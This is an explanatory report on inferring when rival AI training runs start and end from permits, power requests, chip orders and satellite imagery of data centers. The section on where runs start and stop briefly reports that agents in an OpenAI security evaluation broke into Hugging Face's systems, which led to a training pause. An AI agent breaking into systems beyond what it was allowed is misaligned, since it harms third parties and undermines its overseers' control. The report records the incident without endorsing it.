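# How early, and how precisely, outside evidence reveals a rival's AI training run

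## The stages of a training run and how warning is measured

A training run is a continuous block of computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest runs occupy many thousands of specialised chips for months. Early knowledge of a run could help a competitor match it, a regulator test the resulting model before the public can use it, or a state check that others are keeping an agreement to limit training. Outsiders can rarely see inside the data center, so they work from permits, satellite images, electricity use, company statements, leaks and similar evidence.

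Some of these traces are capacity evidence, which shows that a developer has, or will have, the chips and power for a large run. Others are activity evidence, which shows that a run is under way or has taken place. How much warning either kind gives depends on the stage at which it appears.

### From building site to release

Before a large training run, the developer decides how much computing it will want, then builds or rents a data center to supply it. Finding a site mostly means finding enough electricity. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, puts construction of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at around two years, though xAI reportedly finished its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days. Chips are installed next, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs). A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough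 for about 100 American homes.

Energization is when a site or building begins to receive electricity for this equipment. A campus with several buildings can have several energization dates, so part of it may be computing while the rest is still being built. Engineers next run test jobs, which are short computations that expose faulty chips, bad cables and slow software.

Pretraining comes next and is usually the longest phase. Software feeds the model batches of text, images and other data, measures how badly the model predicts them, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The chips work in step with each other on one model, which gives this phase a recognisable pattern of power use. Engineers periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that lets them resume after a failure.

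Post-training changes the same weights further. A large part of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers often do this in several separate runs.

Staff and selected outsiders then use the model before the public does. A recent example is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* reports that an internal version had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science before the model had a release date. AI Central's *Setting The Stage* dates that announcement to 1 August 2026. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organizations.

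### Chips, speed and time

The amount of computation in a run, its compute, is a product of four quantities:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40% utilization, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in total.

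Many other combinations give the same total:

| Chips | Utilization | Days | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 40% | 180 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 40% | 90 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 30% | 120 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 200,000 | 40% | 45 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 400,000 | 40% | 22.5 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

An observer who has counted the chips in a cluster therefore still needs the developer's intended total of operations and the utilization to work out how long the run will last, and developers seldom publish either in advance. The length remains quite uncertain even after the run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, which implies 145 days of computing at 40% utilization and 193 days at 30%.

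Larger sites widen the range further. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus will have a capacity of 2 × 10²¹ operations a second. A single run using the whole campus at 40% utilization would reach 3 × 10²⁶ operations in under five days. A developer would more likely use the extra capacity to train a bigger model, but such a short run would be possible.

The number of chips can also change during a run. Epoch AI believes that developers can, with engineering effort, add newly acquired chips mid-run. A cluster of 50,000 chips that doubles after 60 days reaches the total in the worked example after 120 days. An observer who counted the chips only at the end would have guessed 90 days.

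Calendar time also exceeds computing time. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, gives figures for both. Training the larger version of the model took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a small fraction of a frontier run, and about 6 million GPU hours, or 61 days on 4,096 GPUs. But the developers estimate that a realistic run on that many GPUs takes about 90 days, because the 6 million hours exclude failures, downtime and early performance problems. Someone who knew both the GPU hours and the size of the cluster would still have underestimated the length of the run by about a month.

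### How long frontier runs last

Three to four months is a reasonable estimate for the length of a frontier pretraining run in 2026, though the evidence for it is limited. In a forecast of power demand written with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI notes that many training runs now exceed 100 days. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days for Astra without naming a source. The article also puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, but this range is the duration estimate converted to dollars, so it adds no independent support. At the article's own price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, 100,000 GPUs cost $540 million over 90 days at the low price and about $1 billion over 120 days at the high one.

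The size of the cluster is better established. OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, in its largest training run to date, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at the company, said the GPUs were used for pretraining, according to 吕 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*). *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it prepared the model for release, gives no start or end date for that pretraining.

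Training runs have been getting longer. In 2011, notable image-recognition networks took from a few hours to a few days to train, according to Epoch AI's table of run lengths. In a sample of 38 frontier language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year.

There is an economic reason to expect the growth to stop. A run largely commits its developer to the algorithms and chips available at the start, so with a fixed release date, starting later means training for less time but with better tools. Epoch AI's median estimates are that, each year, better algorithms triple what a given amount of computing achieves and better hardware provides 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Together, these improve the tools by a factor of about 4.05 a year. In the simplest model, the product of tool quality and training time peaks at a duration of 1/ln(4.05)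 years, or 0.71 years. This is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for the longest sensible run. Epoch AI's interval for that estimate is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and the argument is somewhat weaker if developers can add chips during a run.

On the 1.4-fold trend, frontier runs would reach the limit around 2027. The forecast with EPRI is for durations to grow more slowly, by 10 to 20% a year through 2030, because short development cycles are an advantage when progress is fast. If the slower forecast is right, an observer who detects the start of pretraining will have months rather than most of a year before it ends.

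### The gap before release

Developers often announce a model weeks or months after they finish training it, according to Epoch AI. Most of the long gaps involve older models. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* says that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023 and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. It also argues that competition has since pushed companies to release models fairly soon after they finish training and evaluating them.

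Dates from outside testing support this, within limits. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the dates on which external evaluators first received or tested models. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The table adds the release date of GPT-5.5, from Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), and the August announcement about Astra.

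| Model | Earliest dated sign of a working version | Release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Evaluator METR receives a checkpoint, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute receives an early snapshot, 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute begins testing, 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 |
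| Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluator Apollo Research receives a checkpoint, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | Biosecurity group SecureBio begins testing, 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI announces results from an internal version, 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 33 |

Each number is only a minimum for the time between the end of pretraining and release, because a model that evaluators can test has normally finished pretraining. The numbers don't show when post-training ended, since the version an evaluator receives may differ from the one that customers get.

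A legal filing helps date the end of Astra's training. EU rules require developers to summarise their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date of data collection. If data from that day went into the released model, some training took place on or after 6 August, and at most 28 days passed between the last training and the release. The wording is loose ("no later than"), so the inference is reasonable but not certain. If correct, it would mean OpenAI was still training Astra after it had demonstrated the model's mathematics. The gap between the last training and the release may also be longer than OpenAI intended, since it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

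### Where a run starts and stops

The start of a training run is hard to define. Test jobs can use the same chips and code as the real run, and engineers who find a flaw in the first days may discard the weights and begin again. Experiments also use the cluster before and during the main run. Epoch AI counts only the final run in a model's training compute. It estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but probably used more compute on GPT-5's development overall. A cluster may therefore be busy months before the run an observer cares about. Some runs also have no single site to watch, since Google DeepMind has already trained models across several data center campuses.

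A new product does not always come from a new pretraining run. OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 in less than a year, followed by GPT-5.5. The Next Web describes GPT-5.5 as the first full retraining in that series, in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. If that is right, counting each release as a new pretraining run would have given five too many.

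The end of a run is even harder to date, because post-training has no natural last step. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks, after which it continued smaller work under stricter controls. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August, six days before it released the first version. Training for later versions of Astra therefore overlapped with the release of the first. The restart was also gradual, because OpenAI reviewed each workload individually to decide whether it could safely resume.

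From here on, the start of a run means the first day of the pretraining computation whose weights the developer carries forward, and the end means the last day of that pretraining. If training stops and the engineers resume from saved weights, the same run continues, but if they discard the weights, a new run starts. Post-training runs have their own start and end dates.

### Capacity and activity

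The first test jobs mark the line between evidence of capacity, meaning what a developer could do, and evidence of activity. A permit, a chip order or a row of cooling units can support a strong conclusion about the size of a future cluster without showing how it will be used. Epoch AI, which tracks large sites from satellite images, acknowledges that "we often don't know for sure who's using the compute inside of them." It estimates that, across the industry, training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users) each take roughly a third of AI's electricity. On that average, a working data center is more likely to be doing something other than a main training run, although a new flagship site may well differ.

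The same division appears in work on arms-control-style checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet had formal peer review, treats large-scale use as thousands of AI chips for multiple months. To rule out undeclared use, an inspector would have to establish that no one has a hidden data center (a question of capacity) and account for what the known data centers are computing (a question of activity). For the second task, the paper's proposals rely on features inside the chips, devices attached to them, and information from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The paper classes satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements. An outside observer without inspection rights has to rely largely on those supplements.

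Activity evidence can also leave the type of work unclear. Heavy, steady computation at a site might be pretraining, a large experiment or post-training for an existing model, and a statement that a company is "training" its next model may refer to any of these.

### Lead time and warning margin

Five measures describe how much useful warning a piece of evidence gives. Availability lag is the delay between when a signal arises and when the observer can see it. Lead time is the time from when the observer can see the signal to the event it points to, and is negative if the event comes first. Timing resolution is the width of the interval in which the evidence places an event, such as a day, a month or a quarter. Response time is how long the observer needs to interpret the evidence, decide and carry out a reaction, which can range from hours to years depending on the reaction. Warning margin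 is the time left before the event the observer wants to prevent or match, minus the response time.

Suppose an invented company keeps to this schedule in 2027:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 April | A satellite image shows the cooling equipment idle |
| 3 May | The next image shows it running |
| 10 May | The observer receives the 3 May image |
| 14 June | Pretraining starts |
| 30 June | An employee tells a friend that the run began "this month" |
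| 12 July | A newspaper prints the remark |
| 12 September | Pretraining ends after 90 days |
| 17 October | The company releases the model |

The image of 3 May has an availability lag of 7 days. It places energization in the 21 days between the two photographs, so its timing resolution is 21 days. Its lead time is 35 days to the start of pretraining and 125 days to the end. If the observer's government needs 60 days to react, the warning margin for preventing the start is 35 − 60 = −25 days, which means the government would act too late. The margin for intervening before the end is 125 − 60 = 65 days. That margin is comfortable, but it rests on capacity evidence, since on 10 May the observer knows only that a building has power and is giving off heat.

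The newspaper report is activity evidence and arrives two months later, with an availability lag of 12 days. Its lead time is −28 days to the start of the run, 62 days to the end of pretraining, and 97 days to the release. The margin is 2 days for the end of pretraining and 37 days for the release.

But the observer cannot calculate that 2-day margin, because the remark shows only that the run started in June. Even if the observer knew that the run would last exactly 90 days, it could end on any date from 30 August to 28 September, so the margin could be anything from −11 to +18 days. If the run could last 90 or 120 days, the latest possible end is 28 October and the largest possible margin is 48 days.

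## Permits, power requests and chip orders

A company that wants a large data center has to buy land, secure electricity and order equipment long before it can train a model there. Many of these steps leave documents that outsiders can read, and the earliest appear years before the site receives power. Most of the dates in these documents are planned dates, which often change.

### Land, taxes and grid connections

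A developer's first step is to buy land. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that it can take more than four years to get from that purchase to a delivered data center. American land sales normally appear in county records soon after they close, but the buyer is often a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Large developers also hold land in several places and quietly give some of it up, so a purchase is weak evidence that anyone will build.

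Tax agreements tend to be more informative because a local board usually has to approve them in public. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the institute studies data centers, cites one for a site called Goodnight.

The developer also has to ask a utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers then study whether the network can carry the load. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait for a connection at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

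Texas publishes unusually clear figures on these requests. ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, reports the total at each stage every month. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the numbers for April 2026:

| Stage of large-load request | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 |
| Planning requirements met | 22 |
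| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Observed drawing power | 5.9 |
| Total | 445.8 |

Power requests in Texas total more than five times the state's record demand of about 85 gigawatts, and barely 1% of the requested capacity was in use. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 gigawatts of the requests as phantom demand. A developer that wants one data center may request power in several places, and a landowner may request it without having a customer.

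The start dates in these requests are therefore mostly what applicants hope for. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that when the Texas queue was just over 200 gigawatts, most applicants wanted power by the second quarter of 2028 and the last of them by the end of 2031. The published totals also don't name the applicants. Grid officials cautioned in May 2026 that the headline number means much less than it appears to, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*.

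Texas has started to filter its queue of power requests. The state's Senate Bill 6 requires developers to show that they control the site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study. ERCOT (2026) describes a further step, a joint study called Batch Zero. Developers had until 10 July 2026 to submit technical studies, and ERCOT was to tell them in August whether it classed their project as base load, studied load or excluded load. A project that passes is a much better sign of future capacity than a request alone, but ERCOT sends the result to the applicant, so a rival may not learn it.

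Approval to energize is the most useful stage for timing. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) gives separate totals for projects that have this approval but are not yet operating and for projects that are fully operational. An outsider can track both totals month by month, but only for the whole state.

### Air permits and power plants

Air permits reveal more about individual sites. A data center normally needs a permit for diesel backup generators or gas turbines because both pollute. Epoch AI uses these documents to find the number and size of the generators, and applications often give the owner, the address and the number of planned buildings. Backup capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, but it can be much lower, especially at the largest sites. Many local governments put the documents online, but some do not.

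Developers who cannot wait for the grid increasingly build their own power plants, and the approvals for these plants can be quite specific. On 9 June 2025, Ohio regulators approved a 200-megawatt gas plant at Meta's campus in New Albany (Power Magazine, *New 200-MW Gas-Fired Plant in Ohio Will Power Meta Data Center*). *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant* (Gas Processing News, 2025) names Sidecat, a Meta affiliate, as the user of the electricity. The regulators approved a second plant of the same size in September (Ohio Power Siting Board, *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant*, 2025). Williams, the company behind both plants, had already published target dates for them, the third and fourth quarters of 2026, in *Socrates Power Solution Facilities*.

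The same developer then applied for a third plant, of 250 megawatts. Will-Power's *Notice of Proposed Major Utility Facility* puts the start of construction in the third quarter of 2026 and of operation in the third quarter of 2028. The American Public Power Association reports that regulators approved the plant in late June 2026 and that its electricity will also go to Sidecat.

Public schedules can be badly wrong. Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle in New Mexico, depends on its own gas-fired power. When state regulators received the air permit applications on 17 November 2025, the site was publicly scheduled to operate by the end of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues report from the filings that the regulators doubted the plants could stay under a pollution threshold. In March the regulators postponed their decision by three months and ordered a public hearing. Oracle withdrew the turbines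 in April and proposed fuel cells instead.

The fuel cells also need gas, and a pipeline was due by 15 August 2026 under a supply contract from September 2025. The pipeline company applied for federal approval in January 2026. New Mexico refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May the federal regulator opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, but Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

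| Filing or approval | Date | Power due | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Albany, first plant approved | 9 June 2025 | Q3 or Q4 2026 | 13–19 months |
| New Albany, second plant approved | 18 September 2025 | Q3 or Q4 2026 | 9–15 months |
| New Albany, third plant approved | Late June 2026 | Q3 2028 | 24–27 months |
| Project Jupiter, air permit applications (public schedule) | 17 November 2025 | Q4 2026 | 10–13 months |
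| Project Jupiter, air permit applications (SemiAnalysis estimate) | 17 November 2025 | 2029 | 37–49 months |

Apart from the last row, these are developers' targets. They suggest that a power filing usually appears one to two years before the developer hopes to switch the equipment on. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a roughly similar figure from the data firm Sightline Climate, which considers 12 to 18 months a typical build time. The contract behind Project Jupiter's pipeline predated the filing, but that did not make the pipeline's date any more reliable.

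### Chip orders and company accounts

Work on an order for AI chips starts well before delivery. The chip designer reserves production at a factory. It also reserves high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory in one component. Both are often scarce. The factory then takes months to make the wafers. A packaging plant assembles the chips, another manufacturer builds them into racks, and technicians install and test the racks at the data center.

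The early dates in the chip supply chain are largely private. A chip designer reserves memory and packaging capacity for its whole output, so even a leaked reservation would seldom show which customer's cluster the chips were for. The market's average lead time would not establish the delivery date either, because a large buyer may have secured its place in the queue well in advance.

Suppliers of electrical equipment can know about a project long before its neighbours do, because buyers order so early. Most critical items take over a year to arrive, and several large manufacturers have sold their main product lines three to four years ahead, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The quoted wait for one transformer component is three to five years. The big cloud companies order transformers and switchgear well before the walls go up, and buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10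 to 15% up front to hold a place in the queue.

Epoch AI assumes that chips are deployed one quarter after they are sold. This is an assumption about the industry as a whole, and an individual delivery could be much faster or slower. Even with a lag of a quarter, sales figures give little warning, because American rules allow a large listed company 40 days after a quarter ends to file its quarterly report. If a supplier sells chips on 1 July and the buyer deploys them on 1 October, a report filed on 9 November comes 39 days after deployment. If the sale is on 30 September and deployment on 30 December, the same report comes 51 days before deployment. A reader cannot tell from the report when in the quarter the chips were sold.

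The supplier's report may also not identify the buyer. A supplier has to disclose that a single customer accounts for 10% or more of its revenue, but it does not have to name that customer, which may be a server manufacturer that resells the chips. Customs statistics don't identify buyers either. They give monthly totals by product and country, published some weeks after the month ends. Some shipping records name the recipient, but that can be an assembler or a distributor.

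Purchase commitments give earlier notice, because they cover goods and services that a company has promised to pay for but not yet received. Companies usually report them as one total or by year, so a jump suggests more capacity but doesn't show where it will be. Occasionally the terms of a single deal become public. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) describes an agreement by Google to rent 110,000 GPUs at xAI's Colossus 2 site for roughly $920 million a month through June 2029, or about $30 billion in total. Those figures imply about 33 monthly payments, starting in about October 2026. They indicate when Google will get access to the chips, but not what it will use them for. The deal also required no new building, so someone watching only Google's permits would have missed it.

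Statements to investors also give only a rough idea of when construction will finish. In late 2024 the data center operator Core Scientific said it would begin delivering sites to its customer CoreWeave by the middle of 2025. A quarter later it promised 250 megawatts by the end of 2025. A satellite image from 29 October 2025 still showed several buildings at its campus in Denton, Texas, without cooling equipment, and Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the company would miss the date.

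### How often the dates hold

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported, using data from the satellite analytics company SynMax, that nearly 40% of US data center projects due that year were at risk of finishing more than three months late. This is the best-known comparison of announced dates with actual progress. SynMax benefits when announced dates look unreliable because it sells this data, and it used the article to advertise its product.

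in.gr's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα data centers μπλοκάρουν την επέκταση της AI* (2026), a Greek version of the article, explains the method but does not give the number of projects. SynMax uses satellite images to follow each site from land clearing to foundations. It then compares the progress with industry norms from IIR Energy, a research firm that tracks permits and public statements and interviews people on site. In a post with a chart from January 2026, SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress*, the company put its coverage at more than 680 locations and 2,600 projects, but these had completion dates in many different years.

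In June SynMax defined a delay as the difference between a project's construction progress and the online date in the owner's earnings guidance or IIR Energy's records. The April figure was therefore a forecast about projects, most of which still had time to finish. The figure also depends on the target date used. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* notes that companies announce dates years in advance and later move them, so a project that is late by its original target can be on time by its current one.

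That ambiguity may explain part of the dispute over a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle is to equip for OpenAI. The builder had promised the first building for the second half of 2026. By early April, workers had cleared land for six buildings, but only one showed signs of construction. SynMax thought December was the earliest possible date for that building, and late 2027 was more typical of comparable projects. OpenAI and Oracle both told the newspaper that their projects were on schedule.

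SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* later compared the company's forecasts with outcomes. On 8 September 2025, SynMax's database held 168 projects, totalling 11 gigawatts, that were due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 gigawatts arrived on time. For 12 projects, the reported date was earlier than SynMax's earliest estimate, and 11 of them missed the reported date. The average shift in that group was 282 days.

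This is better evidence than the April forecast because the outcomes are known. But SynMax graded itself, most of the startup dates it used were precise only to the quarter, and it forecast when construction would finish, which can be before energization.

The same check found that about 10 gigawatts of capacity came online in the wider market by June 2026. SynMax attributes 5.3 gigawatts of this to projects that it added to its database after September 2025. Its figures for these projects and for those already listed add up to 10.8 gigawatts, so they are rough, but about half of the new capacity was missing from a specialist's list nine months earlier. Some of the missing projects may have had public filings that SynMax had not yet picked up, but an observer relying on the list would have had no warning of them.

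Other estimates of delay cover different sets of projects. Sims's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* reports Sightline Climate's estimate that 30 to 50% of the AI data centers planned for that year would be delayed or cancelled. The estimate covered 140 projects totaling at least 16 gigawatts, of which about 5 gigawatts were under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that the list is full of speculative projects that were never likely to open in 2026. Their own forecast of the capacity that the big cloud companies would build themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months.

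SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, and a stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate, but the objection to Sightline's list is a good one. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past the riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. Such projects should be cancelled less often than those known only from press releases, though Project Jupiter shows that even a well-funded project can lose years over its permits.

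Slippage can also differ between buildings on one site. At a campus that SynMax labels CMH-02, the first unit was due on 30 June 2026 and the second on 31 December 2027. In April, SynMax's median forecast put the first unit six months late and the second more than seven months early. Adding a standard delay to every filing would have made the second estimate worse.

### From a powered site to a training run

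Even knowing exactly when a data center was powered on would not show when a training run took place, since the owner may use the building for other work, such as serving customers. The owner may also change the planned capacity. Meta broke ground on its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in December 2024 with a plan for more than 2 gigawatts, and in July 2026 it raised the figure to 5 gigawatts, according to CNA's *Meta expands Louisiana data center to 5 gigawatts, investment crosses $50 billion*. An estimate of future training capacity based on the original plan would have been less than half of one based on the current plan.

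The tenant may also be unknown, because the deals through which AI developers rent computing are often secret, according to Epoch AI. Company names in the filings may not help. For example, the buyer in the Project Jupiter pipeline contract was Green Chile Ventures, which Knuhtsen and colleagues think is probably an Oracle subsidiary. Many sites are missing from Epoch AI's database, which it estimates covered 45% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity in November 2026 (range 30 to 78%).

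Most of these problems don't arise at the New Albany campus, because its filings name Meta's affiliate and Meta has confirmed that it trains models there. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Meta had finished the first phase of the cluster and used it to train its Muse models. This included pretraining for Muse Wonder, which Meta had presented the week before (Exame, *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão*, 2026).

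The start of that pretraining is still hard to date. If it lasted at least 90 days and ended at least a week before the release, it began by about mid-July 2026. Lee and colleagues say the site was running ordinary web traffic two years before the release, so the earliest plausible start is around October 2024, which leaves a window of about 21 months. The power filings would not have narrowed that window, and they might have misled an observer who took a plant's service date as the start of the run. Neither of the first two gas plants was due before July 2026, and by then pretraining had probably begun on power the campus already had.

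Anyone could know the third plant's site, user and planned quarter of operation (July to September 2028) from its approval in late June 2026, two years ahead. If the plant is on time, and Meta uses its power for a training run and needs up to three months to install and test the chips, the run will start between 1 July and the end of December 2028.

The plant could open late. In SynMax's check, the average shift was 192 days among the 100 projects whose reported date was earlier than SynMax's median forecast. Those projects were data centers, not power plants, so the figure is only a rough guide. A delay of that length would move the latest start to 11 July 2029 and widen the window to just over a year. Meta could also start the run before the plant opens and add the new chips partway through, or use all of the new power to serve its customers.

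## Satellite and aerial images of construction

Satellite and aerial images show how much of the construction described in a developer's filings has been completed. An observer can usually buy these images without the developer's cooperation, so they are a useful check on planned dates, especially in countries that publish few permits.

### From cleared land to computing capacity

Epoch AI's database grew from 13 American sites in November 2025 to 96 sites worldwide a year later. Epoch's analysts usually start from a news report, a company announcement or an older database, then search images of the area. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, they found the site in Madison County by looking for freshly cleared land and for buildings that resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana.

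Once they have a location, they follow the site through several visible stages:

| What appears | Image needed | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land | Free, 10-meter pixels | Construction has begun, but the final size is unclear |
| Roofs | Free, 10-meter pixels | The number and area of the buildings |
| Chillers or cooling towers | Commercial, pixels of 30 cm or less | A first estimate of the power of the computers |
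| Backup generators and substation | Commercial, pixels of 50 cm or less | A check on that estimate |
| Turning fans, water vapor, parked cars | Commercial, pixels of 30 cm or less | The building is probably operating |

The free images come from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission. A warehouse roof can look the same as a data center roof, so analysts look for cooling equipment, generators and a substation together before they classify a building.

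Cooling equipment matters most for the estimate because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which the equipment has to remove. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate the number and size of a unit's fans to the heat it can carry away. The calculation is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. From these, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

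Epoch AI has been able to check its estimates against the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two. It estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the real value. That may be slightly optimistic, because Epoch AI tuned the model on some of the data it used to measure the errors. The analyst also has to identify the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI treated the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover standard Amazon buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

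The last step is to estimate the number of chips from the power. Servers and networks need electricity too, so Epoch AI typically allows about 1.74 watts of IT power for each watt that the AI chips draw. If each chip is rated at 1,000 watts, 100 megawatts of IT power would run about 57,000 chips. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the number could be anywhere from 41,000 to 80,000.

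An image doesn't reveal the type of chip either. Epoch AI normally infers it from what the owner had recently bought. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives about 1,240 per megawatt for the Abilene campus in Texas, which uses newer Nvidia chips. The same cooling equipment in an image could therefore indicate 2.6 times as much computing in Texas as in Inner Mongolia.

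### How long a gigawatt takes

Images of cleared land give the longest lead time of any construction images, but a very imprecise one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the sites Epoch was tracking at the time take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 gigawatt of total power after construction starts. If a satellite photographs land being cleared for such a site on 1 January 2027, the site could reach a gigawatt anytime from January 2028 to August 2030.

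The range describes the largest American projects, and much of it was a forecast. The first project on Epoch AI's list to pass a gigawatt was due to do so in January 2026, two months after publication, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass a gigawatt in July 2026, but its later timeline puts the last two buildings in November, and the campus probably needs both to reach that level.

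The dates of individual milestones are also less certain than they look. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible clearing or from a local permit. To date first operation, it adds 150 days to the date the roof was finished, its estimate of the time needed to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, it waits for evidence of both. A site may also have reached 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts by the time an image or filing first shows it above 1 gigawatt.

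Companies' own dates for when a site became operational aren't conclusive, because some count from when it draws power and others from when its computing clusters come online. Construction also doesn't always continue. Epoch AI found that work on the second phase of Fairwater paused in January 2025, and OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene.

Once a building's roof is finished, 150 days is a reasonable planning figure for the time until it first operates. Estimates from earlier stages of construction vary more. For example, Epoch AI forecast a date of February 2028 for the next building at Horinger, which was under construction in August 2026, by averaging two comparisons that differ by about six months. Earlier buildings there had taken about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and a similar Huawei building elsewhere took an estimated 550 days.

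### Announcements and images at Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checks a company's statements against satellite images. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's database, divides construction into stages: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. The main test case is a 100-megawatt data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. All the images came from free archives.

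| Date | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Image | Two fenced construction yards and temporary storage units |
| 14 October 2024 | Image | Outline of the site and disturbed ground |
| 15 October 2024 | Khazna | Ground broken, operation by the third quarter of 2025 |
| 16 November 2024 | Image | Early stages of a paved road |
| 3 April 2025 | Image | Incomplete foundations |
| 21 April 2025 | Khazna | "Steel structures" complete |
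| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | Images | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over the foundation layer |
| 22 August 2025 | Image | Metal frame close to completion |
| 13 November 2025 | Image | Roof well advanced |

The October image supports the claim that Khazna had broken ground, but it doesn't date the groundbreaking closely because the previous image in the series was taken 164 days earlier. The yards were already there in May 2024, five months before the announcement, but nobody looking at them then would have had reason to expect a data center.

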